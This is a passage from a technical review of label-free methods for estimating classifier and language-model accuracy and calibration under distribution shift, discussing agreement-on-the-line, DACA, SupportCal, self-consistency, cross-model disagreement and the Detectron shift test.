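| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 1.7 |

The difference in slope was statistically significant only for CIFAR-10.2, but the overestimate is positive in all six rows, which would make over-confident models look slightly better calibrated than they are.

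With an exact estimate of accuracy, one could correct a model's confidence as well as check it. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph. When the true accuracy on the shifted data was known, a single temperature was enough to correct confidence on every graph tested, including graphs with up to 18 classes. In a test with artificial shifts, the paper's label-free estimate followed the fall in accuracy closely but not exactly, so the accuracy estimate most needs improving.

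### When the line should hold

In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) worked out when to expect a line in a simple mathematical setting. Their models use random features, like the classifiers of Theisen and colleagues, but predict a number instead of a class. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The inputs follow a bell curve whose spread in different directions changes between training and use, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

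The way models are trained determines whether their disagreement on shifted data is a linear function of their disagreement on familiar data. The relationship is exactly linear if the models have more features than training examples and no penalty on large weights, and if the two models in a pair use different random features, whether or not they share training data. With a penalty, the relationship is only approximately linear. It is not linear when there are fewer features than training examples, or when the two models share their features and differ only in training data.

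When the disagreement line is exact, error follows a line with the same slope but possibly a different intercept. For models that share their training data, the disagreement line passes through zero, but the error line may not. If it doesn't, anyone who takes both the slope and the intercept from disagreement will misjudge every model's error by the same amount, and they can't detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

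In an extreme case of the same theory, disagreement satisfies the linear relation perfectly but gives no information about the size of the error. As the number of features grows, models trained on the same data make increasingly similar predictions, until their disagreement vanishes on both familiar and shifted data, although their shared prediction can still be wrong.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues also tested two-class versions of three image collections, training on 1,000 images with between 3,000 and 49,000 features. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but error did not follow a clear line, especially on Camelyon17 and a collection of corrupted ImageNet images. They attribute this to changes in how the images relate to their labels, which cannot affect disagreement.

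This weakens one of the method's main attractions. Baek and colleagues recommend checking whether agreement follows a line before trusting the estimates. On Camelyon17, this check would have correctly identified the estimates for their neural networks as unreliable, but it would have missed the problem for random-feature models. In an extreme case, a hospital might decide that borderline growths no longer count as tumours. The scans and predictions would stay the same, so every pair of models would agree exactly as often as before. The points would lie on a perfect line and the check would pass, even if the models' accuracy had fallen sharply.

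### Models with a common origin

Many classifiers now start from a large pre-trained model, often called a foundation model, and are trained only briefly for their task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether such models still differ enough for agreement to be useful. In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the features of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and trained only a final layer on top. The runs differed in that layer's random starting values, the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data they used.

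Agreement followed a line in all three cases, but only random starting values gave a line that matched the one for accuracy. With different data subsets or a different order, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, meaning the models agreed almost as often on shifted pictures as on familiar ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true value with random starting values, 37% with different orders and 36% with different subsets.

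This failure is particularly bad for judging confidence because it can hide overconfidence. If the agreement line is the diagonal, ALine-S estimates that accuracy hasn't changed. A model that was calibrated on familiar data would then still seem calibrated, even if its accuracy fell by 20 points while its confidence stayed the same. A close fit wouldn't reveal the error, because the points do lie on a line.

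The result also seems to contradict the experiments with repeated runs, in which different training data produced the most disagreement. The paper offers two possible reasons. The earlier experiments compared the level of agreement with accuracy on familiar data, while this paper measures how much agreement falls after a shift. They also used networks trained from scratch, which moves the weights much further than training only a final layer. Consistent with the second reason, the choice of what to vary between models mattered less when the researchers retrained whole language models, and it made little difference for networks trained at length from scratch.

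Eleven language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, all fell on one accuracy line after training on the same task, and their agreement followed it, even though models from different origins might be expected to differ too much instead of too little. On four sets of questions about unfamiliar texts, ALine-S was off by 2% to 7%, compared with 23% to 27% for plain agreement. On satellite images, where the models were trained on CLIP features, ALine-S was off by 7% and plain agreement by 141%, so the models must have agreed more than twice as often as they were right.

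These averages exclude shifts where agreement did not closely follow a line. The method also failed for pre-trained models used without further training, and the paper warns against using it as the only signal of performance.

### Comparing full probabilities

Schirmer and colleagues applied the same method to divergence disagreement. They used 19 vision models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, drawn from five families of networks and forming 171 pairs. The shifted images had 18 kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog, blur or changed brightness, each at five levels of severity, giving 90 shifted versions of each dataset.

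They first selected the shifts on which every measure of disagreement closely followed a line, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation the line accounts for) above 0.95. Only 22 of the 180 qualified, mostly mild ones and none at the highest severity. Estimates based on the Hellinger distance had the lowest percentage error on 17 of them, and estimates based on ordinary disagreement had the lowest on the other five, all from CIFAR-100.

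Over all corruptions of CIFAR-10, however, ordinary disagreement had the lowest median error, at 8.05%, compared with 10.15% for the Hellinger distance, 16.61% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 19.62% for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Hellinger distance therefore had an advantage only on shifts where all the measures already worked well. It lost that advantage when Schirmer and colleagues compared each vision model with a version of CLIP trained on the same pictures. In that comparison, the Hellinger distance was best on 2 of 17 selected shifts, and ordinary disagreement or the Jensen–Shannon divergence was best on 14.

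Even the 17 wins are hard to interpret, because Schirmer and colleagues score each measure against its own kind of error. They use ordinary disagreement to predict the share of wrong answers, and the Hellinger distance to predict the average Hellinger error. One of these errors may be easier to predict than the other.

Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. If its share of wrong answers goes from 5% to 10%, its ordinary error doubles, but its Hellinger error rises only from 0.26 to 0.29. A useless method that always predicts no change would be off by 50% on the ordinary error and about 10% on the Hellinger error. If we compute these percentages from 1 minus each error instead, they are 5.6% and 4.2%, so the useless method still looks better on the Hellinger scale. To find out which measure of disagreement best predicts wrong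 answers, one would have to score all of them on wrong answers.

The error that goes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence might be the most useful for judging confidence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, known as log loss. A calibrated model's average log loss equals the average uncertainty (entropy) of its own outputs, which anyone can calculate without labels. With two classes, if the model gives its predicted class a probability $f$ and that class is correct with probability $p$, then

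$$\text{log loss} - \text{entropy} = (f - p)\,\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Log loss minus entropy is positive for an over-confident model and negative for an under-confident one. A model that always has a confidence of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33. If it is right 90% of the time, its log loss is also 0.33, but if it is right 80% of the time, its log loss is 0.54. A reliable prediction of log loss on shifted data would therefore show whether a model is over- or under-confident, and roughly by how much, but the fitted lines predicted log loss worse than any other error.

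Divergences were better at separating corrupted pictures from uncorrupted ones. At the highest corruption severity on CIFAR-10, a random corrupted picture had a higher Hellinger disagreement than a random uncorrupted one 83.5% of the time. The figure was 79.5% for ordinary disagreement and 82.9% for low confidence alone, so most of the benefit was available without comparing models.

### Does miscalibration break the line?

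Schirmer and colleagues also tested whether calibration affects the quality of the fit. For every corrupted collection, they averaged CACE over the models and plotted it against $R^2$. As CACE rose, the lines for agreement and for error both became less clear. They had expected this to affect divergences more, since these depend on the models' probabilities, but the fit for ordinary disagreement also worsened. On CIFAR-100, the fit for the Hellinger distance worsened faster.

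*ODP-Bench*, by contrast, concludes that agreement does not necessarily need calibration to predict performance. The benchmark compares ten methods on 29 shifted collections with 1,444 trained models. Its results seem to support this conclusion, because agreement ranked models slightly better on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, even though CACE was higher on RxRx1. RxRx1 contains pictures of cells from different experimental batches, and ImageNet-R shows ImageNet objects as paintings, toys or cartoons.

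Much of the conflict comes from treating three properties as one. Equality means that disagreement equals error, which calibrated votes guarantee. A straight-line fit lets one estimate values on shifted data from those on familiar data, even if disagreement and error are far apart. Correct rank order only means that models with higher estimated accuracy are more accurate. In Baek and colleagues' results for RxRx1, plain agreement missed the accuracy by 8.7 points, so equality failed, but the fitted line missed it by only 0.3.

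Rank correlation and linear fit can also differ. In one case in *ODP-Bench*, a few very inaccurate models produced an $R^2$ of 0.91 between the scores and the true accuracies, while the rank correlation was only 0.48. In another, the points followed a curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.48 and a rank correlation of 0.79. Ranking models well is also easier than estimating their accuracies well. ALine-S ranks models by their accuracy on familiar data whenever its slope is positive, so a positive slope that was badly wrong would still give the same ranking.

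Factors other than calibration can also upset the ranking. Agreement had a rank correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 collections, but it tended to rank worse models higher on Camelyon17 (−0.64) and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays (−0.53). The CheXpert test used only X-rays of women who were ill, a group on which models tend to do badly. *ODP-Bench* suggests that models may be over-confident about such groups because they rely on misleading associations in the training data.

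The reversal could occur because models are wrong on the same cases. If two models each miss 90% of the ill patients and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of those patients. Two models that each miss half agree on only 50%. On a two-class task, agreement can therefore rise as accuracy falls below 50%.

Part of the conflict remains after we separate the three properties. Baek and colleagues found a strong linear relation on RxRx1, and *ODP-Bench* found poor calibration there. The two used different collections of models, but if both findings hold for both collections, a high CACE is not enough to make the linear relation fail. The relation that Schirmer and colleagues found would then need another explanation, and the severity of the corruption is an obvious candidate. Heavier fog can make models over-confident and also affect some designs much more than others, which scatters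 the points.

For ordinary disagreement, the calibration of the models' probabilities can't be the direct cause. Choosing a better temperature for each model would usually lower CACE, but it wouldn't move any point in the plot of ordinary agreement. It would move the points for divergences, so miscalibration may well contribute to the poorer fit there.

Neither result shows whether over-confidence and under-confidence have different effects, because CACE has no sign. $R^2$ is also a poor indicator of the direction of miscalibration. If a shift makes all the networks share more errors, agreement falls less than accuracy, and the agreement line rises above the accuracy line, but the points can still lie close to a line. This happens on CIFAR-10.2, where the $R^2$ for agreement is 0.996 even though the estimates are about four points too high.

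## Experiments that use agreement to correct the confidence of language models

The studies so far measured both disagreement and calibration. Researchers who work on language models have also used agreement to set a model's confidence, then used labels to check whether its calibration improved.

A language model can act as a classifier on multiple-choice questions. It gives a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the largest of these is its confidence. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-trained models usually answer more accurately but tend to be over-confident, while their pre-trained versions are often fairly well calibrated.

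### Borrowing confidence from the pre-trained version

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the pre-trained version as a substitute for labels. Both versions answer the same unlabelled questions. If the pre-trained version gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the post-trained version gives it $q_i(T)$ at temperature $T$, the simplest approach is to choose the $T$ that minimizes the average of

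$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}.$$

Fitting a single temperature to bring the two versions' probabilities as close together as possible leaves the post-trained model under-confident. This overcorrection comes from the questions on which the two versions choose different answers.

Suppose the two versions answer 100 questions with four options each. They agree on 70 questions, where the pre-trained version's confidence is 0.8 and 80% of the shared answers are right. On the other 30, the pre-trained version assigns a probability of 0.4 to its own answer and 0.3 to the post-trained version's answer. The pre-trained version is right on 40% of these, so its confidence is calibrated on both groups. The post-trained version is right on 50% of them, so its overall accuracy is 71%, compared with 68% for the pre-trained version.

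For simplicity, suppose also that the post-trained version has the same confidence in every answer and assigns equal probability to the three remaining options. The best temperature then makes its confidence equal to the average probability that the pre-trained version assigns to the post-trained version's answers. That average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, which is 6 points below the post-trained version's accuracy.

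Half of this shortfall comes from the difference in accuracy. Even if the post-trained version copied the other's mean confidence of 0.68 exactly, it would be under-confident by 3 points, because it is right more often. A proposition by Luo, Wang and colleagues describes this part. If the pre-trained version is calibrated, the post-trained version has the same mean confidence, and they disagree on a share $\pi$ of the questions, then

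$$|\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}| = \pi \times |\text{difference in accuracy on the disputed questions}|.$$

In this example, that is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3 points. (The paper's formula averages the difference over all questions, which counts the disagreement rate twice. The paper also calls the result ECE, although ECE can be larger.) The other 3 points arise because the fit compares probabilities for the same option. On a disputed question, the fit pulls the post-trained version's confidence towards 0.3, the probability of the rejected answer, rather than towards 0.4.

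For some questions, the best temperature is infinite. Suppose there are two options, and the pre-trained version gives the post-trained version's answer a probability of 0.4. No temperature can lower the post-trained version's confidence below 0.5, so an infinite temperature fits best. Luo, Wang and colleagues claim that the same happens with $k$ options whenever the probability is below $1/k$, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the post-trained version's raw scores for A to D are 2.2, 2, 0 and 0, and the pre-trained version's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05. The post-trained version picks A, which the pre-trained version gives a probability below 1/4, yet the best temperature is only about 1.1, because both versions give C and D low probabilities.

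*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the best temperature to be finite. The post-trained version's scores must have a higher average when weighted by the pre-trained version's probabilities than when all options count equally. In this example, the two averages are 1.84 and 1.05. For a whole set of questions, both averages are taken over the set.

Luo, Wang and colleagues solve the problem with Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), which drops every disputed question from the fit. The table shows some of its results as ECE in percentage points. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams.

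| Post-trained model | Questions | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature chosen with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | MMLU | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

DACA did about as well as a temperature chosen with labels. The comparison on MMLU favours DACA because each subject supplied only a few labelled questions, but the results on MedMCQA were just as close. The reference can also be a different pre-trained model. OpenAI does not publish the pre-trained version of GPT-4o, so the researchers used three much smaller pre-trained models from other developers. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2 to between 7.0 and 8.0, and the best-calibrated reference gave the lowest value.

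These gains are measured against uncorrected confidence, so they include both the benefit of matching the pre-trained version and the benefit of dropping the disputed questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues illustrate the second benefit with plots for one model on two MMLU subjects. Fitting the temperature to all questions left confidence well below accuracy, and fitting it to the disputed questions alone made the temperature rise steadily.

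### Letting some disputed questions back in

Dropping the disputed questions can also overcorrect. In the example with 100 questions, it would set the post-trained version's confidence to 0.80, which is 9 points above its accuracy. Keeping 15 of the 30 disputed questions in the fit would give a confidence of (70 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.3) / 85 = 0.71, which matches its accuracy.

Luo, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. The median disagreement between a post-trained model and its pre-trained version was 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, so DACA discards a lot of data. When they gradually put disputed questions back, average ECE fell until roughly 40% to 60% had been readmitted, then rose. Since disputed questions tend to raise the temperature, this suggests that fitting on agreed questions alone had left some over-confidence.

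The right share depends on how often the post-trained version is correct when the two versions disagree, which we can't know without labels. The next table varies only this rate in the earlier example.

| Post-trained version right on disputed questions | Overall accuracy | Share of disputed questions to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 40% | 68% | 74% |
| 50% | 71% | 51% |
| 60% | 74% | 32% |

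Both versions' predictions, confidences and disagreement are identical in all four rows.

SupportCal tries to avoid this problem by giving each disputed question its own weight. It first divides the probability that the pre-trained version gives to the post-trained version's answer by the probability it gives to its own answer. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.75, which means the pre-trained version came close to agreeing. SupportCal then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio over one or more other pre-trained models. If that average is 0.6, the question counts 0.45 times as much as one on which the two versions agree.

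Using two extra models reduced average ECE on MedMCQA from 6.7 points under DACA to 5.1, and all 12 post-trained models improved. On MathQA, using one extra model reduced average ECE from 7.8 to 5.7, and all seven post-trained models improved. But more than half of the MathQA gain came from Yi-1.5-9B alone, whose ECE fell from 19.8 to 11.3. Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options gave a much lower ECE than SupportCal for some models. For Qwen2.5-32B on MathQA, for example, the ECE was 2.1 with averaging and 7.4 with SupportCal.

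For several post-trained models that Luo, Lin and colleagues picked out, weighting the disputed questions by the model's own pre-trained version alone was worse than dropping them. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, this weighting raised ECE from 6.1 to 8.4, and adding another pre-trained model brought it back to 6.1. When the pre-trained version rates the post-trained model's answer almost as highly as its own, it may only be because it gives several answers similar probabilities. Support from other models makes the post-trained model's answer more likely to be right, unless they all share the same mistake.

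Both methods rely on the pre-trained version's calibration as evidence that the post-trained model is over-confident. They use disagreement only to select questions and weight them. But the pre-trained version's calibration is not guaranteed to be good. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, report that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the models they studied, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

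### Asking the same model twice

Zollo and colleagues use agreement more directly. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency is the probability that a second answer matches the first. Estimating it for one question takes many answers, but two answers per question are enough to estimate its average over many similar questions.

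Suppose a model's token probabilities (the probabilities of the pieces of text it wrote) give a score near 0.9 on 200 questions. If the second answer matches the first on 140 of them, the method replaces 0.9 with 0.7. It corrects every score this way using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. After the curve is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

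Zollo and colleagues prove that with enough questions, the corrected confidence matches average self-consistency, whatever the original score was. The bound is too loose to say much for the few hundred questions they used. More importantly, it concerns self-consistency and not correctness. Among answers with a corrected confidence of $c$,

$$|\text{accuracy} - c| \le |\text{self-consistency} - c| + |\text{accuracy} - \text{self-consistency}|.$$

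More unlabelled questions shrink the first term on the right, but only labels can reveal the second.

The second term is the gap between error and disagreement, measured separately at each level of confidence. Averaged over all questions, self-consistency is 1 minus the rate at which two answers disagree, so the method sets mean confidence equal to the agreement rate. The model's remaining average over-confidence is therefore its error rate minus its disagreement rate, and the correction works to the extent that these two rates match.

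It held well enough in the tests to be useful. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on five sets of mathematical or factual questions, in 36 combinations. The table gives averages over all 36. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
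| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, corrected by agreement | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Share of 100 further answers that match | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Learned score and correction, both using labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

The learned score comes from a small model that predicts agreement from the language model's internal state at the end of its answer.

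Correcting the token probabilities with agreement reduced their ECE by almost two thirds but didn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The correction curve moves similar scores together, so it can make them higher or lower but hardly changes their order. The share of 100 answers that matched was by far the best score for ranking answers, but it was less well calibrated than the corrected token probabilities. A good ranking is enough if a hospital only wants to send its least reliable predictions to a specialist.

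Zollo and colleagues also fitted the correction on one kind of question and tested it on another, moving between groups of languages, between two sets of mathematics problems, and between three sets of factual questions. Each entry in the table is an expected calibration error (ECE).

| Shift | Token probabilities | Corrected token probabilities | Corrected learned score | Share of 100 matching answers |
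| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Factual questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

When the correction curve fitted on one set of mathematics problems was applied to the other, the corrected token probabilities were worse calibrated than the uncorrected ones. Without a shift, their ECE in mathematics had been 0.045. The share of matching answers was still well calibrated on the new problems, so agreement remained informative. But the relation between token probability and agreement had changed, so the old curve no longer applied. Someone with unlabelled questions from the new set could fit a new curve, using two answers per question.

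All the models in these experiments started out over-confident, so almost any method that lowered their confidence by a sensible amount would have reduced ECE. The results show that agreement can help determine how far to lower confidence, but not that it can distinguish an over-confident model from an under-confident one.

### When repeated answers are consistently wrong

On harder questions, a model's self-consistency can differ greatly from its accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (2025). Each model answered every question 50 times. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

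| Model | Mean share of answers for the majority's choice | Majority right | Majority wrong when its share is at least 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models but no more accurate than the mini version. If we took its vote share as its confidence, it would be over-confident by 41 points. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong almost half the time. Higher agreement still went with higher accuracy within every model, but weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, a mathematics competition.

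The contrast with Zollo and colleagues, whose models' self-consistency was within about 9 points of accuracy on average, is probably due to differences in both the questions and the models. Their models all reasoned at length, and step-by-step reasoning also reduced over-confidence in Ding's data. Even in their results, self-consistency had an ECE of 0.037 in mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions. Self-consistency that is calibrated on one set of questions can therefore be badly over-confident on another.

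Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same in only 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1's in 56%. Both models also avoided the letter D, whichever answer it labeled. Fifty samples that share a preference for a letter will agree with each other, and drawing more samples won't reveal the bias.

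A more basic limitation is that samples from one model all come from the same distribution of answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question with probability 0.95, about 90% of pairs of its answers will agree on that mistake. A different model might have learned something else and so give a different answer.

### Shared errors between different models

Ding tested how much it helps to use different models by putting the same questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4.1's majority answer matched each Claude model's on 48% to 63% of 46 GPQA questions. The next table covers the questions that GPT-4.1 and a given Claude model both got wrong. Its last column gives an estimate of how often the two would pick the same wrong option by chance, given each model's tendency to choose certain answer letters.

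| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Expected by coincidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus ($p = 0.07$). GPT-4.1 shared a wrong answer with Haiku and with Sonnet on 22% of the 46 questions each, and with Opus on 13%. So, given the overall agreement rates, between 35% and 45% of the answers on which GPT-4.1 agreed with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong.

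The models also answered these questions consistently rather than guessing. On average, about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of the Claude models' samples matched the same model's majority answer. Two models from different companies can therefore each be highly self-consistent, agree with each other, and still be wrong.

Ding calls this comparison exploratory, and it uses little data. The Claude models answered each question only ten times, with no control over the randomness of their sampling. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. All four models disagreed with the official answer on six of the 46 questions, and on one of these they all chose D instead of the official B.

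### A second model as a way to rank answers

Models that share some errors can still help detect other errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question, then run the answer through a second model without having it generate any text. They calculate the probability the second model assigns to each token of the answer and combine these values into a single number called cross-model perplexity. A high value means that the second model would have been unlikely to give that answer.

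The experiments tested small open models on MMLU, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and on TriviaQA (trivia questions, with or without a text that contains the answer). The following AUROC values show how well different signals separate right answers from wrong ones, for pairs in which the second model's accuracy was over five percentage points higher than the first's.

| Questions | Ten answers from the first model | Second model's own answer matches | Cross-model perplexity |
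| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.611 | 0.756 | 0.749 |
| TriviaQA with text | 0.747 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| TriviaQA without text | 0.804 | 0.789 | 0.761 |
| GSM8K | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.623 |

The first column measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning. A single answer from a second model was more informative than this measure on three of the four sets, partly because the second model was more accurate. On GSM8K, one of the second models solved 90% of the problems, so comparing answers with its answers was almost the same as grading them. The main advantage of perplexity is that it takes less compute, because the second model only has to process an answer, not generate one.

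The signal depends on the second model not making the same error. For one pair of models on MMLU, perplexity was about nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both were wrong. For Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which have almost the same accuracy on TriviaQA, the signal's AUROC was 0.42, meaning that it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The first model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions.

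None of these figures measures calibration. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged but make a calibrated model badly under-confident. Perplexity isn't a probability, so converting it into a confidence would require labels or an assumption that replaces them.

### Errors that cancel in comparisons

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of their error models share when they estimate a quantity instead of choosing an answer. Six language models played the part of survey respondents from 12 countries and answered 60 questions that real people had also answered. The study compared the simulated percentage choosing an option in each country with the real percentage, and the simulated differences between pairs of countries with the real differences. An estimate counted as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for sampling error.

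Disagreement between the six models predicted which estimates were invalid with an AUROC of 0.87 for differences between countries but only 0.71 for single countries. If all six models overstate support for a policy by 12 points in both Kenya and Japan, their disagreement doesn't reflect that error. This makes disagreement misleading about each country's percentage, but not about the difference between the two, because the error cancels out.

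The measurements support this explanation. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. Zerhoudi estimated this constant bias from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error for those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement didn't change, because the correction shifted all six models' estimates by the same amount.

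Even for comparisons, low disagreement was far from a guarantee that an estimate was valid. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of invalid estimates fell only from 64% to 55%, excluding estimates whose validity the data couldn't settle.

The study also compares variation among a model's repeated samples with disagreement between models. For five of the six models, variation among a model's own samples barely predicted whether its estimates of differences were invalid, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58. Disagreement with the other models was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. However, within-model variation pooled over all six models predicted invalid estimates as well as disagreement between models did, so repeated sampling can be informative when it draws on several models.

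### What carries over to conventional classifiers

DACA's formula would work for any classifier with a fixed set of classes, but most conventional classifiers have no counterpart to the pre-trained language model. An image network that has only been pre-trained doesn't give probabilities for the classes of a new task. A second network from the same training procedure would be a poor substitute because it is likely to be just as over-confident as the first.

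Dropping the disputed inputs would be a mistake with such a pair. Suppose two networks sort scans into two classes, each with a confidence of 0.95 on every scan, and disagree on 15% of them. Their probabilities already match on the scans where they agree, so DACA would leave the confidence at 0.95. Fitting to all the scans would lower it to 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815. If disagreement equals error, the accuracy is 0.85, so the confidence is 3.5 points too low with the full fit and 10 points too high with DACA. Only the disputed scans give evidence of over-confidence here. With language models, the agreed questions are enough to reveal it because the reference model is already calibrated.

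The method of Zollo and colleagues would also have to be changed for a conventional classifier, which normally gives the same answer every time and so has a self-consistency of 100%. A developer would have to replace the second sample with the prediction of a separately trained network, then fit a curve that maps the first network's confidence to the rate at which the two networks agree. Fitting the curve requires no labels, so someone monitoring the classifier could refit it whenever the inputs changed.

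The corrected confidence would still be too high by the signed gap, which is 3 points for the CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting values and 46 points for the networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The 46-point error would remain even if the developer refitted the curve on the cartoons.

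## Tests of disagreement alarms on shifted and clinical data

Ordinary disagreement missed most of the errors on those cartoons because networks trained in the same way often give the same wrong answers. A developer can instead look for disagreement deliberately by training a second model, called a critic, which must still do well on familiar data but is rewarded for contradicting the deployed classifier on new inputs. The more easily the critic can do both, the more room the familiar data leave for other answers on the new inputs. If they leave a lot of room, the classifier may be wrong about those inputs.

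### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into an alarm called Detectron. It handles each batch of new inputs as follows:

1. Train a critic of the same type as the classifier. The training loss rewards it for predicting the correct labels on the original training data, and for predicting any class except the classifier's on the new batch.
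2. Set aside the inputs on which the critic disagrees with the classifier, and train another critic on the rest. Repeat this until there are five critics or no inputs are left.
3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagreed.
4. Compare this share with the results of the same procedure on 100 batches of familiar data. Raise an alarm if it exceeds 95% of them.

Each disagreement on a batch of $m$ inputs has a weight of $1/(m+1)$. With 50 inputs, disagreeing on all of them has a total weight of 50/51, slightly less than the weight of one correct prediction on the training data, so lowering a critic's accuracy on the training data to get more disagreement doesn't improve its overall score.

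Detectron assumes covariate shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so it would miss a change in a hospital's definition of a tumour. The theorem behind it shows that the inputs must have shifted if a critic is sufficiently more likely to disagree on unseen new inputs than on unseen familiar ones. Despite the term "harmful covariate shift", it does not show that the classifier has become less accurate. The theorem is about unseen inputs, but the practical test counts disagreements on the same inputs that it trains the critics on. Its 5% false-alarm rate therefore comes from the comparison with familiar batches, not from the theorem.

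Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, on tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data (Camelyon17), and on heart-disease records. They trained the heart-disease model on records from Cleveland and Hungary, and the shifted data came from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

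| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 0.23, 0.40, 0.74 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.32 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 0.33, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.14, 0.26, 0.82 | 0.13, 0.32, 0.64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37, 0.54, 0.83 | 0.97, 1.00, 0.96 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35, 0.56, 0.92 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.88, 1.00 |

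The entropy versions measure how uncertain the models' averaged probabilities are instead of counting disagreements. On the tissue slides, disagreement in an ordinary ensemble was almost useless for detecting the shift even with 50 inputs, while Detectron's critics detected it with 10. The ordinary ensemble's entropy detected the shift in 82% of batches of 50, so the ensemble's probabilities had changed noticeably even though its models disagreed about as often as before. Training critics to disagree helped much less on CIFAR-10.1.

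All three shifts reduced accuracy substantially, so these results show how often Detectron detects a harmful shift but not how often it would flag a harmless one.

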